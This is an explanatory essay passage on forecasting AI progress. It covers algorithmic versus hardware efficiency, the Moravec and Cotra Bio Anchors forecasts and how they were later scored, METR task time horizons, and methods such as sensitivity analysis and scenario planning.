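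So the same study supports opposite conclusions, depending on whether progress requires experiments close to the scale of the largest models. Its data on research compute and wages are also limited. A November 2025 essay listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress* calls for new experiments because the existing data and assumptions are less reliable than most people realise.

### Which meaning of "dominate" survives

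The premise that efficiency gains dominate AI progress is probably true of recent growth. Efficiency gains account for more than half of the growth in effective compute at most estimated rates of algorithmic progress. Nearly all of that lead comes from algorithms and data, so the phrase "hardware and algorithmic efficiency" overstates the role of hardware.

People may also mean that AI could not have reached its present level without better algorithms, no matter how much anyone spent. That is true of chess and very likely of language models. But modern algorithms also work poorly on old hardware, so this shows only that better algorithms and better hardware were both necessary.

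The evidence does not suggest that efficiency gains would continue at the same pace if spending slowed. Some algorithmic gains appear only in larger training runs, and some inventions probably need large experiments. A forecaster who treats compute and efficiency as independent will therefore underestimate the effect of a slowdown in compute. In the mixture-of-experts example, if compute grew 2.5-fold a year instead of 4.1-fold, the apparent efficiency gain would fall from 63 per cent a year to about 37 per cent. A forecast that still assumed 63 per cent would be about 2.4 times too high after five years.

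## What the forecasts of Moravec and Cotra got right and wrong

Two well-known forecasts predicted when human-level AI would arrive by comparing the growth of computing power with an estimate of how much the human brain uses. Hans Moravec published his in 1988, and Ajeya Cotra, then an analyst at the funder Open Philanthropy, published hers in 2020. Both were fairly accurate about hardware. But Moravec's date for AI is usually read as far too early, and Cotra decided within two years that hers was about a decade too late.

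### Moravec's forecast

In the book *Mind Children*, Moravec estimated the whole brain's computing speed at 10 trillion (10¹³) operations a second by scaling up from the retina, the part of the nervous system whose computations scientists understood best. From graphs of past computing power, he expected supercomputers to reach that speed by about 2010. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* gives the actual year as 2008. Supercomputers may have reached it even earlier, since Virginia Tech's System X, a cluster of Apple computers built in 2003 for about 5 million dollars, ran at just over 10 trillion operations a second.

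People disagree about when Moravec expected human-level AI. Yudkowsky says he predicted it for around 2010, while other readers put his date nearer 2028. His book gives dates for two machines, a $10 million supercomputer before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030. Which date to use for AI therefore depends on whether AI needed one powerful machine or cheap ones that many researchers could use.

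On the earlier reading, the hardware arrived without the AI. In Yudkowsky's dialogue, Moravec defends his date by saying that two tenfold errors in the same direction would delay it by only about seven years. That would still have meant human-level AI by about 2017.

Moravec's figure also left out training, because it covered only the computation needed to run a mind. A machine doing 10 trillion operations a second would need more than 300 years to carry out the 10²³ FLOP used to train GPT-3, which fell well short of human-level AI.

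### How Cotra's report works

Cotra's report, often called Bio Anchors, counted training computation from the start. In AXRP's interview *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), she said she wanted to know how much computation it would take to train a single model that would transform the world if people used copies of it everywhere. Such a model might fall short of full AGI.

The calculation comes down to one comparison for each future year t:

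$$P(t) = \Pr\left[R \le S(t) \times c(t) \times A(t)\right]$$

R is the computation needed to train such a model with 2020 algorithms. S is spending on the largest training run, c is computation per dollar, and A is algorithmic efficiency relative to 2020. The product of S, c and A is effective compute, so P is the probability that somebody could afford the training run by year t. Building the model could take some years longer.

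Nobody knows R, so Cotra estimated it in six ways and gave each a weight. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* describes these "anchors":

| Anchor | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation a human brain performs during childhood |
| Evolution | Computation performed in evolving humans from the first animals with neurons |
| Neural network, short horizon | A network as powerful as a brain, with little computation per training example |
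| Neural network, medium horizon | The same network, with more computation per example |
| Neural network, long horizon | The same network, with much more computation per example |
| Genome | A network with about as many settings as the human genome has, and a long horizon |

The planning horizon in this table is how long the model has to work on a training example before the result shows whether it did well. METR's task time horizon is a different measure. For a hypothetical model that uses 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and needs 10 trillion examples, training takes 10²⁸ FLOP if each example lasts a second, 3.6 × 10³¹ FLOP if each lasts an hour, and about 3 × 10³⁵ FLOP if each lasts a year.

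Cotra combined the anchors into a distribution with appreciable probability everywhere from 10²⁴ to 10⁵⁰ FLOP. She then chose a single path for each of the other quantities. She expected the price of computation to halve about every 2.5 years for 50 years and then level off. The 2.5-year figure was a compromise between the older halving time of one to two years and the three to four years she saw in data from 2008 to 2018.

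For algorithmic progress, Cotra started from Hernandez and Brown's halving time of 16 months and a range of 13 to 36 months that Paul Christiano drew from Grace's older survey. She lengthened these to between two and three years, or roughly 1.3-fold progress a year. She reasoned that nobody could work directly on reducing the compute needed to train a transformative model that did not exist yet, whereas large groups of researchers could work directly on improving image classifiers.

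According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, Cotra's report gave a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 per cent by 2052 and almost 80 per cent by 2100. Cotra's own median, which took other considerations into account, was 2050.

### The 2022 revision

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Cotra moved her median to about 2040. She put the probability at roughly 15 per cent by 2030, 35 per cent by 2036 and 60 per cent by 2050.

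Her most important reason was that she had required too capable a model, one that could do almost everything a remote worker does, especially scientific research. She now thought that automating most of the work of AI research would be enough. If human researchers would need ten years to build an AI scientist, AI systems that made the field ten times faster would cut that to one year.

The lower bar also shortened the planning horizon. Cotra had thought a transformative model would need to learn hard new skills as quickly as people do, and that training this ability would take examples lasting hours. A model that mainly writes code for AI research might not need that ability. She also gave explicit weight to the possibility that larger versions of GPT-3 would be enough.

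Other evidence moved Cotra's estimates later. Companies had been slower than she expected to build useful products from language models. DeepMind's 2022 finding on the balance between model size and data had the same effect, because she had fixed the size of the model by comparison with the brain. A model a thousand times larger needed about 250 times as much data under the scaling rule in her report, but a thousand times as much under DeepMind's. The finding therefore raised her estimate of R about fourfold for a model that much larger. This puzzled some readers, since the finding also let developers train better models with the same computation.

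Faster algorithmic progress was not among Cotra's main reasons, although one reader asked whether she still assumed a doubling time of 2.5 years when newer data suggested one year.

### Scoring the inputs

In his 2026 review for Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander compares Cotra's growth rates with later estimates from Epoch AI. He finds that her rates for spending and computation per dollar were close, although she didn't account for training runs getting longer. In the table below, Cotra's rate for physical compute is the one implied by his other two figures for her forecast.

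| Yearly growth | Cotra's forecast | Epoch AI's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Physical compute | 2.8× | 3.6× |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.3× | 3.0× |
| Effective compute | 3.6× | 10.7× |

On a logarithmic scale, algorithmic efficiency accounts for about three-quarters of the shortfall. The size of her error is uncertain because the figure of 3.0 is an estimate with a wide range, but few published estimates are as low as 1.3.

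Alexander says Cotra admitted that she was least certain about algorithmic progress, but she actually wrote that she had spent the least time on it. She singled out her hardware price forecast as the most likely to be "knowably mistaken", because she had neither read the chip industry's technical forecasts nor interviewed any experts. That forecast turned out well. She knew that her inputs were weak, but she did not identify the one that would cause the most error.

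The review draws on John Crox's 2025 report card on a successor to Cotra's model. Tom Davidson built the successor for a report published by Open Philanthropy. He wanted to estimate how long AI would take to go from readily doing 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to doing all of them. He estimated that this would require 10,000 times more effective compute. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* reports that the transition would take about three years in his model, because AI would speed up hardware and software research along the way.

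*Takeoff speeds update*, which appears to be Crox's report card, says effective compute grows about 2.5-fold a year in Davidson's original model, against roughly 12-fold in Epoch's data. Alexander gives a higher figure of 3.6-fold for both Cotra and Davidson. Much of the difference between Davidson and Epoch was again in software. Davidson assumed that research inputs would grow by 18 per cent a year plus population growth, and that each doubling of inputs would yield 1.25 doublings of efficiency. Leaving out population growth, efficiency then improves only about 1.23-fold a year (1.18^1.25). To match Epoch's threefold rate, the post raises the growth of inputs to 2.4-fold a year (2.4^1.25 is about 3).

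The post also lowers the compute requirement for full automation, which Davidson had assumed to be 10³⁶ FLOP with 2022 algorithms. It estimates that companies could have automated about 2.5 per cent of AI research tasks with the systems of late 2024, then uses Davidson's curve to work out how much more compute the rest would take. This gives a requirement of 2 × 10³² FLOP, 5,000 times less than he assumed.

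| Version of Davidson's model | Full automation of the economy |
|---|---|
| Original | 2040 |
| Epoch's growth rates only | late 2034 |
| Lower requirement only | 2032 |
| Both changes | late 2028 |

The post then allows for slower growth in spending and considers several scenarios, which gives a mean of about 2030. Alexander writes that recalculating the model "with Epoch's numbers" gives 2030, but growth rates alone move the forecast only to late 2034. The rest of the shift comes from the lower requirement, which depends on the 2.5 per cent figure. *Takeoff speeds update* calls that change debatable and says a true value of 0.25 or 15 per cent would shift the results substantially.

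### How much one growth rate can move the date

A simplified calculation shows why the algorithmic rate mattered. According to Alexander, Cotra's report puts AGI about twelve orders of magnitude beyond GPT-3 in effective compute, a trillionfold increase. The table shows how long that increase would take at constant growth rates.

| Assumption | Yearly growth | Wait | Date, starting in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
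| Cotra's rates | 3.6× | 21.6 years | 2041 |
| Only the algorithmic rate corrected | 8.3× | 13.0 years | 2033 |
| All rates corrected | 10.7× | 11.7 years | 2031 |

Correcting the algorithmic rate removes 8.6 of the 9.9 years of error. But the first row assumes constant growth, which gives a date about a decade earlier than Cotra's own median. She expected spending to rise quickly at first and then slow, since developers can't keep multiplying their budgets once a training run costs tens of billions of dollars.

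A second hypothetical case comes closer to Cotra's result. Suppose effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year for about 14 years, then spending stops rising and further growth comes only from cheaper hardware and better algorithms. If hardware price-performance and algorithmic efficiency each double every 2.5 years, growth slows to 1.7-fold a year and the trillionfold increase takes until about 2052. If algorithms instead improve threefold a year, the increase is complete by 2033, before spending levels off. Correcting the rate of algorithmic progress therefore brings the date forward by 19 years, compared with 9 in the first case.

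These examples treat algorithmic progress as independent of spending, which it may not be.

The planning horizon also matters, because going from one-second to one-hour examples multiplies the requirement by 3,600. At growth of 3.6-fold a year, this adds 6.4 years to the wait. Alexander argues that the choice of anchor made little difference, because the high and low ones cancel out and the middle one alone gives almost the same answer, but this is true only of the average.

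### What tournament forecasters expected

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on topics related to existential risk. Some questions matched inputs to Cotra's model: the price of computation, the cost of the largest AI experiment, and the gain in training efficiency over AlexNet.

Rose Hadshar, writing with the institute, ran the model with the superforecasters' answers in place of Cotra's. This gave a 35 per cent chance that transformative AI would be affordable by 2070 and a 60 per cent chance by 2100, whereas Cotra's own inputs had given about 46 per cent by 2050. The superforecasters themselves expected even slower progress than these results imply. In the main tournament, their median chance that economic growth would exceed 15 per cent by 2100 was 2.75 per cent, compared with 19 per cent for experts.

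By Epoch's estimates, some of the tournament's forecasts for 2024 were already wrong in 2023. The forecasters had probably underestimated progress. The record for the most expensive training run can only rise and the record for the lowest price can only fall, so a forecast that fails early was too low on spending or too high on price. The forecasters had two more years of data than Cotra and a much shorter period to predict, but their general forecasting skill did not make up for missing a change in the trend.

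### Objections to the method

Yudkowsky objects to using the brain as a guide. Neurons rarely fire more than a few hundred times a second, so a brain must work in parallel, while a chip can carry out a billion steps one after another. Some tasks that take a brain an enormous number of operations could therefore take a chip far fewer. He also estimates that the brain's computation is about half a million times less energy-efficient than physics allows, and he expects its algorithms to be wasteful too. On this view, a new kind of AI could reach human level with much less computation than any estimate based on the brain.

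Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy, replied that he treated Cotra's estimate as a soft upper bound on the arrival date. If training a very large network by known methods would work by the middle of the century, a better idea could only bring the date forward. On this reading, Yudkowsky's argument is a reason to expect AI sooner, as Yudkowsky himself did. The report is also harder to prove wrong, because early arrival would not count against it.

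A soft upper bound also needs hardware to keep improving. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* argues that her model reaches enormous amounts of compute by 2100 mainly because it assumes fast gains in price-performance. A commenter on the post who works in the chip industry adds that the cost of a leading factory doubles about every four years. If that continued, one factory would cost as much as the world's yearly output by about 2080. The post gave an 80 per cent chance that Cotra's hardware milestones were too optimistic, but so far price-performance has improved faster than she assumed. The objection is stronger against her late-century figures than against her median.

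Yudkowsky also expected a change of method that no measure of algorithmic progress would capture. Alexander replies that none had occurred by 2026. Reasoning models changed the trend, but he does not think they are the kind of change Yudkowsky meant. He credits Yudkowsky with a sound argument for earlier dates, which is that either existing methods would succeed quickly or researchers would look for better ones long before the 2050s. AGI has not arrived, so a new method could still prove necessary.

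The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that Cotra's elaborate model mostly restated the assumption that Moore's law, in the loose sense of ever-cheaper computation, would continue. Alexander disagrees, because every forecast has background assumptions and this model was still useful for turning them into a date. But he thinks Nostalgebraist was right in a broader sense, because one or two roughly guessed numbers determined the result. Nostalgebraist had remarked in passing that the algorithmic forecast was based on a single paper about image classifiers.

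Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, thought the model was overconfident because it used single values instead of ranges for quantities such as algorithmic efficiency. In the simplified case, a forecaster who considered algorithmic rates of 1.3-fold, 2-fold and 3-fold equally likely would get waits of 21.6, 16.1 and 13.0 years. Two-thirds of the probability would then fall at least five years before Cotra's date. Hobbhahn also guessed correctly that algorithms would improve faster than she assumed, but he had two more years of data than she did.

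*A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* makes the same point about missing ranges but concludes that the forecast should move later. A reader replied that extra uncertainty also makes early dates more likely.

### Whether the answer came first

A commenter on the review in Astral Codex Ten suspects that social pressure had more or less settled Cotra's answer in advance. If she had used a higher rate of algorithmic progress, the commenter suggests, she might have adjusted something else until the date sounded reasonable again. The commenter attributes this to the motivated reasoning that affects most people, not to dishonesty.

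Alexander replied that Cotra had little room to adjust this input because only one relevant study existed, and that her date would have been much too late even if she had rounded the study's result in the other direction. The simplified case supports him. With the study's unadjusted 16-month halving time, the wait is 18.0 years, only 3.6 years shorter than with her rate and still 6 years longer than with Epoch's figures.

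The commenter answered that Cotra's 2022 update shortened her timelines in about five ways, none of which was simply a faster rate of algorithmic progress. A reasonable version of the model could therefore have given an earlier date in 2020. Cotra had also written that she changed her mind mostly by thinking and talking to people rather than because of events, and her views moved in the same direction as those of the people around her.

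This shows that Cotra had choices, but not why she made them. She revised her forecast before the release of ChatGPT, which caused the largest shift in opinion. She had also published a spreadsheet that let anyone replace her numbers. The commenter concedes that the suspicion is hard to test.

### How each side can claim the case

Sceptics can point out that the largest measured error was in algorithmic progress, the kind of quantity they call unpredictable. Cotra used the best study available and still underestimated it badly. Davidson made a similar mistake three years later. Forecasters' errors also ran in both directions, since Moravec's date, on the usual reading, was too early. The most prominent model has moved by one or two decades, and anyone who had planned around a median in the 2050s would now have to explain why.

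Defenders can reply that the mistake was easy to find because Cotra wrote down every input, so critics could replace a single growth rate and see how the date changed. Her basic idea, that AI would improve as effective compute grew, has held up well. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that succeeded her, kept that idea but replaced the part that was hardest to check. It now estimates the required compute from METR's task time horizons instead of from biology.

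That replacement still leaves R to judgement, because someone must decide which time horizon is long enough. Nobody can yet check Cotra's date either. Alexander calls her conclusion twenty years too late by comparing it with newer forecasts, not with the arrival of AGI. If AGI comes in 2050, her median will have been right even though effective compute grew much faster than she expected, because she will also have underestimated how much effective compute AGI needed.

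## What a forecast is good for when one factor is uncertain

Forecasting could still be useful even if, as sceptics claim, efficiency gains drive most AI progress and nobody can predict them. A forecast can rule out extreme answers and show which unknown number affects the forecast date most. Forecasters can also extrapolate AI capabilities directly, without estimating how much of the improvement came from better algorithms.

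### What hardware trends can rule out

In the debate over Yudkowsky's 2021 essay, Carl Shulman listed conclusions that a forecaster can draw from hardware without knowing how fast algorithms will improve:

- Evolution produced human intelligence, so AGI is very unlikely to need far more computation than evolution used. This assumes that human intelligence was not an extraordinary stroke of luck, which fossils and other evidence can help to check.
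- An AGI that runs on less computation than an insect's brain is less likely than one with a mid-sized budget.
- The chance of AGI is unusually high while developers are increasing compute quickly, because they are covering much of the distance between existing systems and an amount that would surely be enough.
- AGI will probably arrive this century, and more likely in the earlier part of it, if each tenfold increase in inputs is about equally likely to be the one that suffices.
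- If chips stop improving and inputs stagnate, the chance of AGI in any given year falls.

Erdil (2025) gives a numerical example of this reasoning in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, an essay for Epoch AI. He assumes that an evolutionary search would need at most 10⁴⁵ FLOP to find algorithms as good as the brain's. AI developers had probably used between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰ FLOP in total by early 2025, and he expected that total to grow a thousandfold by the end of the decade. Starting from 10³⁰, a thousandfold increase covers three of the 15 remaining orders of magnitude. If the compute required is equally likely to fall in any of them, the chance of success by 2030 is 20 per cent. Erdil halves this to allow for errors in the model, though he thinks the true figure is higher because developers can make up for worse algorithms with more training.

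These numbers illustrate Shulman's last point. The chance of success rises by about 4 percentage points a year, but it would rise by only about 1.2 points if total computation grew just as fast as the price-performance of chips, at 1.49-fold a year.

Another participant in the debate objected that better software might change the hardware AGI needs by more than 20 orders of magnitude, and that software is much harder to predict. That much uncertainty leaves a wide range of possible dates for AGI. Effective compute would take 19 years to grow by 20 orders of magnitude at Epoch AI's estimate of 10.7-fold a year. It would take 31 years if spending stopped growing and only chips and algorithms improved.

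The bounds also don't determine where the probability lies between them. Someone who thought finding the right algorithms would take at least 10³⁵ FLOP could accept both of Erdil's limits and conclude that the chance of success by 2030 was zero. Hardware trends therefore exclude the most extreme views, such as AGI being certain to take centuries, but a forecaster has to choose among the rest by judgement.

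### Finding the number that matters most

If a forecast has explicit parts, a researcher can vary one input at a time and see how much the result changes, which is called sensitivity analysis. The table applies this to a hypothetical forecast in which physical compute grows 4-fold a year, algorithmic efficiency grows 3-fold a year, and AGI needs a million times today's effective compute. With those values, AGI would be 5.6 years away.

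| Input changed | Range tried | Wait | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in physical compute | 2.5-fold to 5-fold a year | 6.9 to 5.1 years | 1.8 years |
| Growth in algorithmic efficiency | 2-fold to 6-fold a year | 6.6 to 4.3 years | 2.3 years |
| Effective compute required | a thousand to a trillion times today's | 2.8 to 11.1 years | 8.3 years |

In this example, uncertainty about the requirement affects the forecast more than three times as much as uncertainty about algorithmic progress, the factor sceptics usually stress. But the input with the largest effect isn't always the best one to study. Researchers can narrow the range for algorithmic progress by retraining old models, while nobody knows of an experiment that would reveal the requirement in advance.

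In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, the top of the range for efficiency growth on a fixed task is nearly five times the bottom, while the range for growth in research labour spans less than a factor of two. Better measurements of efficiency would therefore improve the paper's results more than better counts of researchers, unless those results are much more sensitive to labour than to efficiency.

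The strongest reason for doubt comes from Luke Muehlhauser, who studied AI timelines for Open Philanthropy. He reported in 2016 that he could sometimes change another forecaster's mind about one part of a model, such as how to extrapolate from decades with little investment, but that this rarely changed their overall estimate. He suspected that the parts had never determined the estimate, and that his own forecasts might have the same problem. If so, a sensitivity analysis would vary numbers that the forecaster added afterwards to justify an intuition.

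Publishing the model lets other people test it, as they did with Cotra's. But sensitivity analysis covers only the inputs somebody thought to include. The table has no row for the possibility that today's methods would never produce AGI, however much compute developers used.

### Extrapolating capability itself

Forecasters can avoid splitting progress into compute and algorithms by measuring capability directly. The best-known example is METR's task time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how the organisation calculates it:

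1. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt a set of tasks. The length of each task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, or an expert's estimate where there are no reliable timings.
2. An AI model attempts each task six times, and a program scores the results.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the length of the task.

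Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write the curve as

$$\ln\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right) = \alpha - \beta \log_2 t$$

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, α reflects the model's ability, and β is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The chance is 50 per cent when the right-hand side is zero, so the 50 per cent time horizon is 2^(α/β). If t is in minutes, α is 8 and β is 1, the horizon is 256 minutes. The same model's 80 per cent horizon is 98 minutes. Both figures measure how long the tasks take a person, and the AI usually finishes them much faster.

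*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, which introduced the measure, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR (2026) used a larger set of tasks and found faster growth in recent years. The last column below shows how long the horizon would take to grow from the 320 minutes METR measured for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 167 hours, a working month for a person.

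| Models included | Doubling time | Growth per year | Wait for a one-month horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold | 2.7 years |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold | 1.8 years |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold | 1.2 years |

None of these estimates requires a figure for algorithmic progress, because the models' results already include its effects. Estimates of that progress vary widely, but the three estimated waits differ by only a year and a half.

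Extrapolation assumes that the mix of causes stays the same. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate that algorithms account for 46 per cent of the growth in time horizons and compute for the rest. If compute stopped growing and algorithms improved at the same pace, the doubling time would lengthen from 131 days to about 285. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the updated figures, predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of compute spending and could no longer grow as quickly.

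METR could not easily check that prediction, because the best models had become too capable for its tests. In May 2026 it added a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Only 31 of its 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those.

In November METR published a new version, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), with much longer tasks and some that call for judgement. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues add in the full title that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful.

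The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. With a doubling time of 131 days, that error would shift the date at which any given horizon is reached by about five months.

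However, a tenfold increase does not always mean the same amount of progress. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. They do not dispute the exponential growth. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026), which proposes a rival hypothesis, notes that METR's exponential fits past results with an R² of 0.98. A close fit can't rule out a later slowdown, because the early part of an S-shaped curve also looks exponential.

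### Tasks that AI cannot do yet

Erdil argues that extrapolation works for tasks AI can already do at some basic level but fails for tasks it can't do at all. His example is a table of what AI could do that Andrew Ng published in the *Harvard Business Review* in 2016. The table omits programming, mathematics, reading comprehension and image generation, all of which had become important by 2025. Nobody could have extrapolated scores on those tasks from systems that could not attempt them.

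For such tasks, Erdil recommends starting from what the human brain needs. He estimates that a brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, which over the roughly one billion seconds to age 30 gives 10²⁴ FLOP of training. AI developers passed that amount around 2023 without matching people in many areas, so he concludes that better algorithms are what's missing. His alternative therefore depends heavily on algorithmic progress, which sceptics call unpredictable. It can show that a task is possible, but it gives only a rough idea of when AI will be able to do it.

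METR's tasks are mostly in software, and programs can score them. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields but very different time horizons. It expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares the extrapolations with work inside AI companies. He calculates that models succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Horizons extrapolated from METR's data and Epoch AI's capability index are 33 and 41 times longer. Some of the difference was expected, because METR times people who are new to a project, and an expert who knows it may be up to ten times faster.

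A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or 1.8 years with a doubling time of 131 days. If performance on real work were improving as fast as test results, the extrapolation would be early by about 1.8 years. But Naam reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly than the extrapolated one between June and October 2026, so the gap was widening. His figures depend on adjustments for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, and they cover only a few months. Even so, they are a serious objection to using test results to predict when AI will automate research.

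### Uncertainty in both directions

An unknown requirement can be lower than the central estimate as easily as higher, so doubt about a forecast is not in itself a reason to expect slow progress, although people sometimes treat it as one. The error formula for technology costs is symmetrical in the same way. In the hypothetical forecast above, a tenfold error in the requirement moves the date 11 months earlier or later.

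Uncertainty about the growth rate affects the forecast date less evenly. If effective compute grows 12-fold a year, a millionfold increase takes 5.6 years. It takes 3.9 years at three times that rate and 10.0 years at a third of it. The slow case adds 4.4 years, while the fast case removes only 1.7, so if the three rates are equally likely, the average wait rises to 6.5 years. This gives sceptics a reason to allow for very late dates but not to dismiss early ones, because making the slow case more extreme doesn't make early dates less likely.

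In the most recent large surprise, METR found that progress at Anthropic was faster than expected. METR spent 11 weeks inside the company for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's main estimate that scores on Anthropic's capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times during the year, as Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

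The size of the speed-up is uncertain. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's wider range for the speed-up, 1.3 to 3 times, and METR's warning that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may overstate the improvement. If progress stayed 1.3 to 3 times faster, a ten-year wait would shrink to between 3.3 and 7.7 years.

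### Forecasts compared with the alternatives

People who reject careful forecasts still have to plan for some future, and they usually do it with a less explicit method. Hanania, in *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, says that people who consider AI a normal technology look at market indicators, while those who expect extreme outcomes listen to people in the industry. Investors and employees may know things that aren't in public data, but both have money at stake, and their assumptions about algorithms are hard to see.

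Another common method is to assume that AI will just do more of what it does now. Erdil criticises an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI will raise economic output by about 0.7 per cent over ten years. The calculation starts with the 20 per cent of work, by wages, that language models could affect, and assumes that automating 23 per cent of it would be profitable. Erdil thinks this is reasonable for a slightly better language model, but it leaves out every task that AI might learn to do in those ten years. Leaving those tasks out is implicitly a strong forecast that AI won't learn to do them.

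Many people also list the abilities AI lacks and guess how long each will take. Muehlhauser used this method when he predicted in 2016 that machines would not match typical workers in most professions within ten years. He admitted he had never seen anyone make such guesses with much more than intuition. He also suspected that people with no idea when a technology will arrive tend to say 10 to 50 years, because anything sooner seems to need a clear plan and anything later seems overconfident.

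Tests of long-range forecasts are rare. *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016) describes one of the best known. In 1967, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute published a list of 100 innovations they considered very likely by 2000. Richard Albright later had eight experts rate each one, and they judged about 45 per cent accurate. Kahn and Wiener had written that they would "probably agree" with 90 to 95 per cent of the claims, so Muehlhauser concludes that they were hugely overconfident.

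The panel rated the forecasts of cheap worldwide communication, business use of computers, satellite broadcasting and lasers highest. Among the lowest rated were human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining. Computing forecasts may therefore be better than technology forecasts in general, but four items from each end of a list are weak evidence. Nobody recorded what other experts expected in 1967, so we can't tell whether informed people without the book would have done better or worse than 45 per cent.

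Muehlhauser also cites a 2012 review by Carie Mullins, the most thorough he had seen, which found that quantitative trend analysis usually gave more accurate technology forecasts than expert judgement or any other method. But he put very little weight on forecasts of human-level AI that extrapolated hardware trends. A trend can predict the price of computing because people measure that price every year, but nobody measures the distance to human-level AI, and estimates of the brain's computation differ by many orders of magnitude.

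Forecasts of AI based on judgement have not done well either. In a 2014 survey of the most cited AI researchers, the median respondent gave machines an even chance of matching typical workers by 2050. The average answer was 2072, with a standard deviation of 110 years. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament predicted even slower progress than Cotra did, and the institute has since said that the median expert is probably underestimating AI progress.

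Trend forecasts have also been too low. Using data up to April 2026, researchers forecast the time horizon of models that answer without writing out their reasoning. Their median forecast was that it could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* finds that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, had probably already reached 15 to 40 minutes. By contrast, Naam finds that *AI 2027*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in 2025, overestimated the length of real-work tasks AI can complete by a factor of more than 100.

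Trend models seem to do better than judgement at predicting quantities that people already measure, but no one has shown that they do better at predicting what AI will be useful for. To settle that, researchers would need forecasts from both methods on the same AI questions, made at the same time and scored many years later. The existing collections of AI predictions cannot replace such a test. Muehlhauser found that about 70 per cent of the forecasts in one of them came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of futurists, and people questioned by a single interviewer in 2011 and 2012.

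### Combining models and planning for several futures

When a trend is in doubt, forecasters can use several methods at once. In 2013 Muehlhauser recommended that they combine several models, weighting each by how well it fits the question, and then adjust the result for anything specific they know. He was responding to a common dispute in which one person compares AI with past computing trends, another compares it with past failures of AI, and each insists that only one comparison is valid.

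Suppose a trend model gives a 70 per cent chance of AGI by 2040, an expert survey 30 per cent, and the record of comparable inventions 10 per cent. With weights of 50, 30 and 20 per cent, the combined chance is 46 per cent. A forecaster who loses confidence in the trend might halve its weight and share the freed weight between the other two methods in the same proportions as before. This lowers the combined chance to 34 per cent but still leaves a usable forecast.

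The final adjustment can matter as much as the weights. In 2000, for example, only someone who understood current leakage and heat had reason to doubt that clock speeds would keep rising.

Combining models works best when their errors are independent, and in AI they often aren't. Muehlhauser thought that Moravec's and Kurzweil's hardware extrapolations had influenced many of the experts in later surveys, so agreement between the surveys and the extrapolations is weak evidence that either is right. Averaging several poorly supported models can also make a forecast look broad and careful when none of the models deserves much weight.

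Scenario planning doesn't rely on a single forecast. The planner separates what seems settled from what is uncertain, describes a few different futures, and looks for actions that make sense in all of them. Choosing early signs of each future also helps the planner recognize which one is arriving.

In 2014, Vipul Naik took it as settled that Moore's law in its familiar form was ending, and described three possibilities for computing over the next 10 to 15 years. Computing might slow to doubling every 10 to 25 years, as in other advanced industries; it might keep doubling in under five years; or a new kind of machine, such as a quantum computer, might take over. In all three cases, he expected better algorithms and dividing work among many processors to become more important.

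So far the second scenario has been closest, because the price-performance of AI chips has doubled about every two years. The expectations common to all three scenarios have also held up well. A company that invested in parallel software in 2014 would have benefited without knowing how fast chips would improve.

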